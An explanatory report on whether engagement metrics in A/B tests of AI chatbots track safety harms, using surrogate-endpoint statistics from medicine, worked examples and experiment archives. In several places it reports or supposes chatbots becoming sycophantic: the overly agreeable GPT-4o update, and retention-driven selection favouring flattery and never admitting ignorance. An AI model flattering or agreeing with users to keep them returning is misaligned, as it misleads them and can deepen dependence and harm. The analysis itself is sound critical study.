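# Engagement metrics and safety outcomes in experiments on AI products

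## What AI companies measure in experiments, and what counts as safety

An A/B test is an experiment in which a company randomly assigns users to different versions of a product and compares the results. Websites and apps have long relied on such tests, and AI chatbot companies now use them to help decide which model changes to release. These companies mostly measure use, such as return visits or minutes spent, and quick ratings by users. They can collect this data automatically within days, at almost no cost. Harms from a chatbot, such as dependence on it, a reinforced delusion, or bad medical advice that the user follows, are rarer and take longer to appear. Whether the quick measurements carry any information about these harms is an open question, and it matters because companies routinely base release decisions on those measurements.

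Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) describe industry practice in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, drawing on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and well over 100,000 experiments a year, each typically lasting between three days and three months. The participants all agreed that platforms care most about long-run business results, and that experiments cannot run long enough to observe them. So even when safety isn't being considered, platforms use a week of clicks and visits as a proxy for a longer-term result, usually the number of people still using the product months later. Most of this experience comes from feeds and search engines, and Sigerson and colleagues say only that a similar problem may exist for chatbots.

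### How an A/B test works

Suppose a company rewrites its chatbot's system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation, so that the chatbot disagrees with users more often. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps that come before a new version reaches users. Staff run the candidate model on sets of test questions in mathematics, coding and chat, and experienced testers talk to it at length. Safety evaluations follow, which at that time mostly covered malicious users and the model's answers on subjects like suicide and health. If the candidate still looks promising, a small share of users gets it.

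Software converts each account's identifier into an effectively random number, which determines the version that user gets. *Enabling Creative Exploration for Vibe Design Agents* (2026) reports a test of an AI design tool in which software sorted users into 1,000 buckets. Each version went to 1% of users for four days, in case something broke, and then to 10%. Because the two groups differ only by chance at the start, any later difference too large to be chance is the effect of the change.

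How large is too large? Say that each group has 10,000 people, and that 40% of the control group and 41% of the group with the new prompt come back within a week. The treatment effect is one percentage point. Its standard error, a measure of how far luck alone would typically move it, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.40 \times 0.60}{10{,}000} + \frac{0.41 \times 0.59}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.0069,$$

or about 0.7 points. A 95% confidence interval reaches roughly two standard errors to either side, here from −0.4 to +2.4 points. Zero lies inside it, so the company cannot rule out that the new prompt did nothing. With 100,000 people in each group the same one-point gap has an interval from +0.6 to +1.4, and the doubt is mostly gone.

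Real effects on retention, the share of users who come back within a set period, can be far smaller than that. *SERM* (2026) reports that a language-model ranker for a search engine raised 14-day retention by 0.0359% in a test, with a p-value of 0.0278 (the probability of a gap at least that big if the change had no effect). Detecting an effect this small generally takes millions of users. Counting rare harms also requires large samples. If a harm affects one user in 10,000, each group in the small test above would contain about one case.

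The workshop participants described experimental results as one of several inputs to the decision that follows, alongside judgments of drawbacks and benefits that the metrics leave out. Companies can override those judgments. In April 2025, OpenAI released an overly agreeable update to its GPT-4o model that test users had liked, although some expert testers had doubts about it.

### What the common metrics record

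Companies define their metrics in slightly different ways, but for a chatbot they mostly fall under the headings below.

| Metric | What it records | Why it is cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | Minutes of use per person per day | The server already stamps every message with a time |
| Session length | Minutes or messages in a single visit | It comes from the same log, cut wherever the user goes quiet |
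| Quick return | Whether the user writes again within minutes or hours | The answer is in by the end of the day |
| Daily, weekly or monthly retention | Whether the user comes back within the period | It needs only an account and a date, though a monthly figure takes a month |
| Approval rating | A thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or a choice between two answers | The user does the judging, on the spot and unpaid |

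The fullest public account of engagement metrics for a chatbot is Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes 15 generations of a model that plays characters in social chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In each test, Meta typically gave the new model to 10% of traffic and the current one to another 10%, then compared the groups over a week on two metrics. "Engagement breadth" is the share of periods in the week in which a user was active, averaged over everyone in the group. "Engagement depth" is the average total use among people who used the product at all. One of the better versions raised breadth by 4.47% and depth by 18.2%.

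The second definition, depth, covers only people who use the product, and the new model may change who those people are. Randomisation makes the two whole groups comparable, but not the users within each. If the new model attracts many occasional users, depth can fall even though no individual is using the product less.

Approval ratings come only from users who choose to give them, and they come before those users can find out whether the advice was good. A confident wrong answer can therefore get the same thumbs-up as a right one. Usage counts similarly don't distinguish someone who opens the chatbot every night because it explains chemistry well from someone who does so because they have nobody else to talk to.

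### What counts as a safety outcome

A safety outcome is a harm, or the absence of one, that a change is supposed to affect. When OpenAI wrote about the GPT-4o update, it named mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour as the areas of concern. Other harms include delusions that a chatbot reinforces and dangerous advice that a person acts on. For teenagers, concerns also include conversations about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders.

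All of these are things that happen to people. Companies and outside testers usually measure how the model responds instead, and good results on one don't guarantee good results on the other. Nie and colleagues, for instance, describe a safety system that checks the model's output, using automatic classifiers that screen prompts and replies, human review of doubtful characters, and a round of deliberate attacks on each new model before release.

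Outside tests usually measure the product's behavior too. Testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026, tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for under-18s. The product consistently refused explicit sexual roleplay. But no parental alert arrived when testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts with linked parents. These results are good evidence of how the product behaves when someone tests its limits, but test prompts can't show how many teenagers came to harm.

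A rough way to connect the two is to break harm into parts:

$$\text{harms} \approx \text{risky conversations} \times \text{share with a bad response} \times \text{chance that a bad response hurts someone}$$

Tests of model responses estimate the middle term, the rate of bad responses in risky conversations. Engagement most directly affects the first term, the number of those conversations. If a new model gives bad responses half as often but draws people into twice as many risky conversations, the number of bad responses stays the same. The formula also misses some harms, such as dependence on a chatbot, which can develop over hundreds of conversations, none of which a reviewer would flag.

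### Goal, evidence or guardrail

People who argue about engagement metrics are often arguing about different uses of them. The simplest use is as the goal. Nie and colleagues say they set out to improve engagement breadth and depth, and they count seven of their eight publicly deployed models as successes because both measures rose. This use involves no inference about safety, because higher engagement is itself the aim.

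Offering a usage figure as evidence that a product has become safer is a much bigger step. OpenAI came close to doing this in its first report on teenage use, covered in a Reuters story carried by Geo News, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). Besides the average in the headline, OpenAI said that fewer than 2% of teenagers used the chatbot for more than three hours at a stretch. It also said that in nearly half of the teen conversations where a reminder to take a break appeared, the user took one or ended the chat within five minutes. According to the story, OpenAI was trying to show with this last figure that its steps to regulate teenage use were working.

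The reminders may have worked, but many chats end within any given five minutes, and finding out how many would have ended anyway would require a randomly chosen group of teenagers who saw no reminder. Even a proven effect on session length would not show that teenagers were safer. Average use can also be low while the few very heavy users, who may well be the ones to worry about, are in serious trouble. The findings about missing alerts came out on the same day. OpenAI disputed them, saying that alerts can take hours to become active and that much of the testing may have finished too early. The testers replied that some of their accounts had been linked for long enough. Data on minutes of use per day could not settle this dispute.

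A company can make more modest use of a measurement by treating it as a guardrail. It sets a limit on how much the measurement may worsen and holds back any change that exceeds the limit. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), on an assistant that suggests code to programmers, uses recurring engagement as a guardrail. The experiment had other targets, and the company tracked engagement to catch a model that met them by undesirable means, such as offering less useful suggestions or interrupting people more.

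When a company tests a safety change, a guardrail metric shows how much the change reduces use. If a chatbot starts urging people in distress to call a crisis line and monthly retention slips slightly, the company still needs another measurement to learn whether anyone is better off. But some safety changes are meant to reduce use. A successful break reminder would shorten sessions and so fail a guardrail on session length, and a company that applied the rule mechanically would reject the reminder.

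### The dispute over return visits

OpenAI said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) that it does not measure success by time spent or clicks, and cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for. It said that less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked. The company does track whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that they find ChatGPT "useful enough to come back to." It added that its interests align with its users' because people who find the product helpful will want to keep paying for it.

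There are good reasons to treat return visits as a sign of usefulness. A return visit is harder to get than an extra minute of scrolling, especially when users can easily switch to a rival chatbot. Unlike a thumbs-up, it also comes after the user has had some time to find out whether the previous day's answer helped. OpenAI claimed in that passage that return visits show usefulness, but did not claim that they show safety. It treated delusion and emotional dependency as separate problems, to be handled with better detection and expert advice.

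Critics reply that people also return to things that harm them. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet-policy clinic, offers a "cynic's" reading of OpenAI's later promise not to optimise for time spent, in which the company will optimise for retention instead, and then for revenue. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in February 2026, goes further in *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*, a *New York Times* essay that DT Next reprinted. She cites reports that the company already optimises for daily active users, and infers that it probably does so by making the model more flattering. She warns that this can leave people more dependent on it.

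The essay *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* describes how a company could end up with models that retain users, even without bad intentions. If the company releases only the changes that keep retention up, its models will gradually acquire whatever behaviors keep people around. These include real helpfulness, but also agreeing with everything the user says, ending each answer with another question, and never admitting ignorance in case the user tries a competitor. The essay acknowledges that each test yields only a yes or a no, which is very little information to steer a model with, and expresses doubt that the process had shaped models much by late 2025.

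Neither side defends time spent as a metric, and the critics do not deny that useful products bring people back. The two sides disagree about how much of a rise in return visits comes from usefulness and how much from flattery or dependence, and counting return visits does not separate these causes. Frequent users can even be better off on average while a change that increases frequent use makes users worse off, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

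The evidence therefore has to come from elsewhere, and there are several kinds. Archives of past A/B tests can show how well a week of use predicts months of use, but the long-run outcome they record is nearly always itself a measure of use. Field experiments that recorded both use and harm address the question directly, though mostly for products other than chatbots. Researchers who train models on engagement or approval can see how this changes the models' answers, but not how it affects the people reading them. Randomised trials with chatbot users can measure appeal and wellbeing in the same person, but only while the trial lasts. Observational studies of deployed chatbots cover far more people, but they can't establish whether heavy use made people unhappy or unhappy people use chatbots heavily. A single well-documented failure can prove that a bad release can have good metrics, but not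 how often this happens.

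## When a change in a proxy tells you about the outcome

Medical researchers have worked on this problem for decades. The outcome they care about is often death, and a trial may need ten years to record enough deaths to compare two drugs. They would rather measure something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure or tumour size, which they call a surrogate endpoint. An AI company that worries about emotional dependence but counts return visits is also using a surrogate, and the same mathematics applies.

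### Surrogates in medicine

In the 1980s, many researchers accepted a surrogate if it correlated well enough with the true outcome. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a stricter definition, under which a valid test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Write $T$ for the treatment, $S$ for the surrogate and $Y$ for the outcome. Leaving aside the timing of events, the definition comes down to two criteria:

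$$Y \perp T \mid S \qquad\text{and}\qquad Y \not\perp S$$

The left-hand criterion requires that once you know the value of a patient's surrogate, also knowing which treatment they received doesn't help you predict the outcome. All of the treatment's effect has to show up in the surrogate. The right-hand criterion requires only that the surrogate helps predict the outcome.

A surrogate that captures all of a treatment's effect on the outcome is hard to find. Prentice considered using diagnoses of advanced breast cancer as a surrogate for deaths from breast cancer in trials of screening. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that women outside it have almost no risk of dying from the disease, but narrow enough that women inside it have the same risk whether or not they were screened. Widening the definition makes the second condition less likely to hold. Tumour shrinkage also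 fails as a surrogate for survival if one of the drugs is poisonous, because the poison kills patients in ways that don't involve the tumour.

The best-known failure of a proxy comes from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial. Some people have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack, and doctors hoped that suppressing these beats would prevent sudden death. The trial's researchers picked patients in whom a drug suppressed the beats, then randomly assigned them to the drug or a placebo. Journal Watch's *final report cast study* (1991) gives the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients taking them (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), so the drugs more than doubled the death rate even though they suppressed the extra beats.

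Surrogates sometimes predict outcomes correctly, but not always. US regulators approved the diabetes drug Jardiance because it lowered blood glucose, and later results showed that it also reduced cardiovascular deaths (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025, *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*). They also approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, because it cleared plaque from the brain, but it turned out not to help patients, and the manufacturer withdrew it.

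### The surrogate paradox

Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, gave the worst kind of failure its name. In the notation of Yin, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities*, $\text{ACE}(A \to B)$ is the average causal effect of $A$ on $B$, and higher values of $S$ and $Y$ are better. The surrogate paradox is then

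$$\text{ACE}(T \to S) > 0, \qquad \text{ACE}(S \to Y) > 0, \qquad \text{ACE}(T \to Y) < 0.$$

It looks impossible at first, especially if the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate. Yin and colleagues repeat an example by Chen and colleagues, with assumed numbers, that shows how it happens. A heart drug goes to two kinds of patient:

- For 30% of patients, a controlled heartbeat raises the chance of survival from 0% to 98%. The drug makes control less likely for them, reducing it from 98% to 79%.
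- For the other 70%, control hardly matters, and raises survival only from 98% to 99%. The drug raises their chance of control from 2% to 99%.

On average, the drug raises the chance of a controlled heartbeat by 62.2 percentage points, and a controlled heartbeat raises the chance of survival by 30.1 points. But the drug lowers the chance of survival by 4.9 points, because it controls the heartbeat of people who didn't need it controlled and disturbs the heartbeat of people who did.

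This definition requires the surrogate to cause better outcomes. Statisticians also use a looser definition, which only requires the surrogate to correlate with better outcomes. The looser definition is more relevant to return visits, since a company can easily see that returning users are doing well but can't easily show that returning is the reason.

Three conditions together rule the paradox out. Hughes, Thiébaut and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers*, set them out as follows, where the superscript 1 marks what would happen to people under the treatment and 0 what would happen without it:

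- The outcome improves, or at least gets no worse, as the proxy rises: $P(Y^a > y \mid S^a = s)$ never falls as $s$ increases, in either group $a$.
- The treatment raises the proxy across its whole distribution: $P(S^1 > s) \ge P(S^0 > s)$ for every $s$.
- No harmful effect remains once the proxy is held fixed: $P(Y^1 > y \mid S^1 = s) \ge P(Y^0 > y \mid S^0 = s)$ for every $s$.

A short argument shows why these are enough. Let $m_1(s)$ be the average outcome of treated people whose proxy is $s$, and $m_0(s)$ the same average for the control group. Then

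$$E[Y^1] = E[m_1(S^1)] \;\ge\; E[m_0(S^1)] \;\ge\; E[m_0(S^0)] = E[Y^0].$$

The left inequality holds because the treatment does no harm when the proxy is held fixed, so replacing $m_1$ with $m_0$ cannot raise the average. The right inequality holds because $m_0$ never falls as the proxy rises, and the treatment shifts the whole distribution of the proxy upwards.

The requirement about the whole distribution is easy to overlook because dashboards usually show only an average. Suppose everyone uses a product three days a week, and after a change half of them use it seven days a week and the other half use it one. The average rises from three days to four. But if going from three days to one harms a person more than going from three to seven helps, the change does more harm than good, even though more use is better for everyone.

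The conditions are stricter when the proxy is measured repeatedly, as it can be when users return to a product. The version in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Jointly Longitudinal Outcomes and Surrogate Markers* (2026) requires that the treatment never lower the proxy, whatever the proxy's history up to that point. A feature that people try eagerly in the first week and avoid in the fourth does not meet this condition.

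Hsiao and colleagues point out two limits of these conditions. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a proxy that violates one may still lead to the right conclusion. Researchers can also check them only in a study that measured the outcome, so they can't check them in a new experiment where they need the proxy because the outcome wasn't measured.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a chatbot has two kinds of user. Ordinary users make up 98%, and of these, 60% return within the week and 0.05% suffer serious harm. The other 2% are vulnerable users, of whom 40% return and 2% suffer serious harm. When the company tests a warmer version, the return rate rises to 62% among ordinary users and 50% among vulnerable ones. The rate of serious harm rises to 3% among vulnerable users and stays the same among ordinary ones.

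Overall return goes from

$$0.98 \times 60\% + 0.02 \times 40\% = 59.6\% \quad\text{to}\quad 0.98 \times 62\% + 0.02 \times 50\% \approx 61.8\%,$$

and overall harm from

$$0.98 \times 0.05\% + 0.02 \times 2\% = 0.089\% \quad\text{to}\quad 0.98 \times 0.05\% + 0.02 \times 3\% = 0.109\%.$$

Harm has risen by about 22%, in a test that most companies would call a clear success.

To see which condition fails, split each group by whether people returned. Assume for simplicity that, within each kind of user, returning has nothing to do with coming to harm. For a million users in each group, the numbers are:

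| | Users | Harmed | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control, returned | 596,000 | 454 | 0.076% |
| Control, did not return | 404,000 | 436 | 0.108% |
| Warmer version, returned | 617,600 | 604 | 0.098% |
| Warmer version, did not return | 382,400 | 486 | 0.127% |

In both groups, people who returned came to harm less often than people who didn't, so a better proxy goes with a better outcome. The warmer version also raised the proxy across its whole distribution, which for a yes-or-no measurement means that more people returned. But the condition about leftover harm fails. With the warmer version, the harm rate rose from 0.076% to 0.098% among people who returned and from 0.108% to 0.127% among people who didn't. Warmth hurt some vulnerable users in a way unrelated to whether they came back that week.

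An analyst with only the control data would have drawn the opposite conclusion. Returning users come to harm less often in that data, but only because vulnerable users, who come to harm far more often, are also less likely to return. Breaking retention down by type of user would make the error worse, because retention rises by ten points among vulnerable users, compared with two among other users.

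The test would give little warning, even if the company counted the harms. With 100,000 users in each group, the difference in return rates is about ten times its standard error. But the expected number of harms is 89 in one group and 109 in the other, a difference of only about 1.4 standard errors, which could easily occur by chance.

A strong enough link between returning and safety might make up for this. Yin and colleagues derived a test for yes-or-no measurements where the treatment acts only through the proxy. It rules out the paradox if the causal effect of the proxy on the outcome is larger than a threshold calculated from the data. If warmth acted only through return visits in this example, returning would have to raise a person's chance of avoiding harm by more than 97.8 percentage points to pass the test. Even on the most favourable assumptions, the control data allow an effect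 of at most about 60 points, because most of the people who stayed away also avoided harm. The same problem arises with any rare harm unless nearly everyone returns.

### Combining several proxies into an index

If one proxy misses part of the effect, several together may miss less. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, develop this idea for long-run outcomes like earnings. They start with two sets of data. The experiment records who received the treatment, their short-run measurements $S$ and their background characteristics $X$, but ends before anyone knows the outcome. A separate set of observational data records $S$, $X$ and the outcome $Y$, without the treatment. The method has three steps:

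1. In the observational data, fit a model that predicts the outcome from the short-run measurements: $\mu(s, x) = E[Y \mid S = s, X = x]$. This prediction is the surrogate index.
2. Calculate the index for each person in the experiment.
3. Compare its average in the treatment group with its average in the control group.

With a linear model, the treatment's effect on the predicted outcome is the sum of its effects on each measurement, each multiplied by that measurement's weight in the prediction. If a company had data on the outcome from some source, it could use this calculation, rather than argument, to judge whether a small gain in thumbs-ups makes up for a small loss in session length.

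The result equals the true long-run effect under three assumptions. Assignment to the treatment must be as good as random, which an A/B test provides. The short-run measurements must capture the whole effect of the treatment, as in Prentice's criterion. And people with the same measurements and background must have the same expected outcome in both sets of data, which Athey and colleagues call comparability. They prove that data of this kind can't contradict these assumptions, taken together, because the treatment and the outcome never appear in the same dataset.

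Athey and colleagues tested the method on a completed experiment, a job-training programme in California with nine years of results from four places. They hid the long-run results for one place, Riverside, and predicted them using the other three. Predictions based on employment, earnings and welfare records from the first six quarters came close to the real nine-year effect, with standard errors 35% smaller than those from waiting for the full results. This is encouraging, but the main proxy and the outcome both measured employment, the proxy after a year and a half and the outcome over nine years. Netflix's tests of the method on its own experiments likewise predict later retention from earlier behaviour. Predicting emotional harm from return visits is a much harder task for the method.

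In the invented example, the index predicts a fall in harm when harm actually rises. Applying the control group's harm rates to the numbers of users who did and didn't return under the warmer version gives a prediction of 883 harms per million users, compared with 890 in the control group. The actual number is 1,090. Adding each user's vulnerability to the model improves the prediction only to "no change", because the model still uses the control group's 2% harm rate for vulnerable users, which the warmer version has raised to 3%. To predict the rise, the model would need a measurement that changes when harm does, such as how often users tell the chatbot that they have stopped seeing friends.

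Athey and colleagues make a similar point about advertising. Clicks on informative adverts are associated with purchases, but a clickbait advert attracts clicks from people who have no interest in the product, so an index built on clicks alone would overestimate sales. Adding the time people spend on the seller's site reduces the error. How much this helps depends on the added measurement, and for a chatbot, extra time could reflect the same problem as extra clicks.

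### Correlation across users and across experiments

A release decision depends on whether *changes* that bring users back more also leave them better off. Many arguments for engagement metrics instead rest on a comparison between users. For example, users who come back more may be more satisfied or report fewer problems. The relationship across users can differ completely from the effect of a change, as it has in medicine.

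Some women with breast cancer receive drugs before surgery, and in some of them no trace of the tumour remains by the time of the operation. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) reviews an analysis of 12 randomised trials with 11,955 patients. Women whose tumour had disappeared had a rate of relapse and similar events 56% lower than the other women. But when researchers compared the trials, they found that a treatment's effect on tumour disappearance was almost unrelated to its effect on relapse. The trial-level $R^2$, the share of the variation in one treatment effect that the other can account for, was 0.03, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.25.

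A model by Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules*, shows how far apart the two relationships can get. Let $A$ be 1 for people who get the new version of a product and 0 for everyone else, and let $X$ be some trait that half of people have. The proxy and the outcome are

$$S = A + \alpha X + \varepsilon_S, \qquad Y = -A + \alpha X + \varepsilon_Y,$$

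where the $\varepsilon$ terms are random noise. The new version raises everybody's proxy by 1 and lowers everybody's outcome by 1. The correlation between $S$ and $Y$ across people is nevertheless

$$\rho = \frac{\alpha^2 - 1}{\alpha^2 + 5},$$

which is 0.94 when $\alpha = 10$ and approaches 1 as $\alpha$ grows. For a chatbot, $X$ might be a job in which the chatbot is really useful. People with such a job use it more and are happier with it, and this swamps the effect of the new version in any comparison between people.

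Buyse and colleagues give this kind of confounding as one reason the surrogate failed in breast cancer. Another is the treatment's direct effect on the outcome, such as a drug's toxicity or the extra harm from warmth in the invented example. They put most weight on a third reason, which is what doctors do after they see the surrogate. A woman whose tumour hasn't disappeared may get more aggressive treatment, which can improve her survival and erase the difference between the drugs. A company that shows break reminders or crisis lines to its heaviest users creates the same problem, because its response to the proxy changes the outcome.

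To measure how changes in retention relate to changes in harm, a company would plot each past experiment as a single point, with its effect on retention along one axis and its effect on harm along the other. An experiment with ten million users still gives only one point, so a company can have enormous amounts of user data but almost no evidence about this relationship, particularly if it never measured harm in most of its experiments.

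Such an analysis can show that a proxy predicts the outcome well. In eight trials of drugs given after surgery for one type of breast cancer, Buyse and colleagues found that effects on disease-free survival predicted effects on overall survival with an $R^2$ of 0.85, though the trials all tested closely related treatments. A strong relationship can also weaken over time. In advanced colorectal cancer, the corresponding $R^2$ for time until the disease worsens fell from 0.98 in an early set of trials to 0.46 in a later one, after doctors had more drugs to give once the disease had worsened.

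### Choosing the best of many changes

Companies test many changes and keep the ones with the best numbers, which can make those numbers a less reliable guide to outcomes. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, observed in the 1970s that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. This is now known as Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure."

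Suppose that across all the changes a company might make, effects on retention and on users' wellbeing have a correlation of 0.6, and both follow a bell curve. Among the top tenth of changes by retention, the correlation is only about 0.3. These changes differ less in their effects on retention, so retention is a weaker guide to which of them are better for wellbeing. Choosing the change with the largest effect on retention still improves wellbeing on average in this case, though by less than its retention figure suggests.

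Things can go much worse if some changes raise the proxy in a way that has nothing to do with the outcome. Take another invented example, in which 19 out of 20 candidate changes make a chatbot more useful. Each raises retention by somewhere between 0 and 1 point, with every value equally likely, and raises wellbeing by the same amount on some suitable scale. The remaining one in 20 makes it more flattering, which raises retention by 1.2 points and lowers wellbeing by 0.5. Across all candidates, the two effects have a healthy correlation of 0.4. The company tests a number of candidates and releases the one with the highest retention:

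| Candidates tested | Chance that a flattering one wins | Average effect on wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | +0.45 |
| 5 | 23% | +0.53 |
| 50 | 92% | −0.39 |

Picking the highest-rated of a few candidates does some good. But a group of 50 will almost certainly include a flattering one, and it always gets the highest rating. You could not have predicted this from the correlation between ratings and outcomes across all candidates. Training a model directly on users' approval ratings applies the same kind of selection much more strongly.

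Selecting by a proxy can backfire even without flattery. Xu and colleagues consider treatments that improve both the proxy and the outcome for everyone, but that only half of the people can receive. If the people who gain most on the proxy gain least on the outcome, choosing recipients by the proxy does worse than choosing them at random. The same problem can arise when a team has ten good ideas, but time to build only five, and chooses among them by the proxy.

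The table leaves out how people respond to the target. Once staff learn that releases depend on retention, they will propose more changes that raise it. Athey and colleagues mention "teaching to the test", where scores rise but later earnings don't. In their terms, the new changes may break comparability, because the old data on how retention relates to wellbeing come from a time when fewer people were trying to raise retention.

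### Why the direction depends on the change

Higher engagement can't be a general sign of either safety or harm, because changes to a product affect use and harm through different mechanisms.

A company might block people who use its chatbot to write threats or run scams. This should reduce harm but also lower retention, because the blocked people can't come back. If they make up 0.5% of users and 80% of them would have returned, retention falls by 0.4 percentage points. That is a large drop for this kind of test, and a strict guardrail on retention would stop the release.

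Suppose the company now fixes an error that made the chatbot give dangerously wrong doses for common medicines. Harm falls again, but this time retention may rise, because people who get correct answers have more reason to trust the product. The warmer chatbot in the worked example raised both retention and harm. A chatbot that starts refusing ordinary health questions may lose users and leave some of them worse off if they had no other source of advice. Harm rises in one of the two cases where retention rises and falls in the other, and the same is true of the two cases where retention falls.

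Under Prentice's 1989 definition, a surrogate is valid only for the particular treatments being compared. Blood pressure may serve as a surrogate for heart disease in a trial of blood pressure drugs, but it is unlikely to work for drugs that lower cholesterol. Smoking records could be used to compare how well anti-smoking lessons prevent lung cancer, but they would be useless for testing a pill meant to prevent it. Prentice thought it was impractical to search for a surrogate that works for every treatment.

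Even a good archive of experiments may mislead, because a correlation between retention and safety calculated from one mix of product changes needn't hold for another. If a company spent last year fixing errors, retention and safety would have risen together in its experiments, but the relationship may reverse if it spends this year adjusting the chatbot's personality.

A proxy can still be useful, but only within a single kind of change. Athey and colleagues suggest that researchers build a library of indices, each checked against several studies of similar programmes. A company could do the same for changes to how a chatbot responds to people in distress, for example, if it measured harm in enough experiments on such changes to see whether any quick measurement tracks harm.

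Statisticians have also developed methods for estimating how badly a proxy might mislead in a new experiment. Hsiao and colleagues start with an old study that measured both the proxy and the outcome, and generate many altered versions of the relationship between them. They then calculate how often the new treatment would be harmful, given its observed effect on the proxy. If even slight alterations often produce harm, the good result on the proxy is weak evidence. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, are more cautious and score a proxy by its worst case. If the data can't rule out that the proxy and the outcome respond to treatment in opposite ways, the score shrinks towards zero, which is the score for ignoring the proxy. Both methods need at least one earlier experiment that measured the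 outcome.

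## How well short-run engagement predicts long-run engagement

Few companies have an archive of experiments that measured harm, but many have hundreds of experiments that measured use for months. These longer experiments provide the best evidence for quick metrics. Most companies are trying to predict long-run use, and short tests predict it well if two weeks of data usually lead to the same decision as two months.

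### Two weeks against two months at Netflix

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, re-examined 200 tests of the algorithms that personalise Netflix for each member. The tests had 1,098 arms, each a new version that Netflix compared with the existing one. Every test had run for at least 63 days, so the researchers could compare what Netflix would have decided after 14 days with how the test turned out.

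They used a simple kind of surrogate index, whose only inputs were the early values of the outcome itself. If $Y_{it}$ is the outcome for member $i$ on day $t$, the model is

$$\frac{1}{63}\sum_{t=1}^{63} Y_{it} = \beta_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{14} \beta_t Y_{it} + \epsilon_i.$$

Zhang and colleagues estimated the weights $\beta_t$ once from the same members' behaviour before the test and once from another test in the same part of the product. They then applied the index to the first 14 days of each test. Both sets of weights gave much the same predictions, which on average were neither too high nor too low.

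If Netflix had launched every arm with a positive and statistically significant effect, its decisions at 14 days would have matched its decisions at 63 days about 95% of the time. Of the arms launched at 14 days, 79% would also have been launched at 63 days (precision). Of the arms launched at 63 days, 65% would also have been launched at 14 days (recall). None of the arms launched at 14 days would have been significantly worse at 63 days.

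The 95% agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because most arms have no detectable effect. The three percentages imply that about 105 of the 1,098 arms qualified for launch at 63 days, so launching nothing would have agreed with the 63-day decision about 90% of the time. The 14-day rule would have launched about 86 arms, including 68 of those 105.

Netflix may still do better with short tests, even though they miss a third of the good changes. Zhang and colleagues calculate that Netflix could make up the loss by running about 53% more tests, and that two-week tests would leave room for up to 300% more. This assumes that the extra ideas are as good as the old ones and that their benefits add up.

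Some of the agreement was guaranteed, though, because the first 14 days make up 22% of the 63-day average. A change that raised viewing only during those days would still raise the average. The two estimates also come from the same people, so if keener viewers happen to land in the treatment group, both will be too high, even if the change did nothing. If the noise were independent from day to day, chance alone would give the 14-day and 63-day averages a correlation of $\sqrt{14/63} \approx 0.47$. Heavy viewers tend to stay heavy viewers, so the correlation due to chance is probably higher.

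Much longer experiments also suggest that products built around short-run engagement get more long-run engagement. Social media companies rank posts mainly by how likely a user is to click, reply or share. *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023) reports that experiments typically find 1% to 9% more daily users in the long run with such a feed than with posts in date order. Twitter kept a group of users on a date-ordered feed from 2016. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that years later they were seeing about 38% fewer posts a day than users on the normal feed. Ranking by predicted clicks doesn't explain all of these differences, because the normal feeds also included many other adjustments, some of them for quality.

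### When the early result has the wrong sign

Most participants at the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe did not consider sign changes between short-run and long-run effects a common problem. They thought published work exaggerates the problem because reversals make better stories. Microsoft researchers looked for experiments in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction, and found none.

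Effects change size much more often. Pinterest tested badges, the small markers that tell people something is waiting for them, and the number of daily users rose by 7% at first but by only 2.5% in the long run. Pandora, an internet radio service, varied how many adverts people heard, and some effects after a year were more than double those after two months. On social media, a change in ranking takes about a month to reach half of its eventual effect on daily use. If the effect builds up along an exponential curve, it has reached only about 15% of its final size by the seventh day:

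$$1 - 2^{-7/30} \approx 0.15.$$

A week-long test can therefore get the direction right and still badly underestimate what is at stake.

The participants named three kinds of change where reversals are more common. In games, aggressive selling can raise revenue until players get fed up and leave. Pricing tests can mislead when people book long before they travel, because a short test sees an unrepresentative part of the bookings. The third kind is changes to the quality or relevance of content, which produced all of these cases:

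| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some of its corrections for low-quality posts | Posts seen up about 0.4% after a month | Overall activity lower after two years |
| Facebook sent only the relevant notifications | Time spent down at first | Time spent up after a year |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the holdout after three months |
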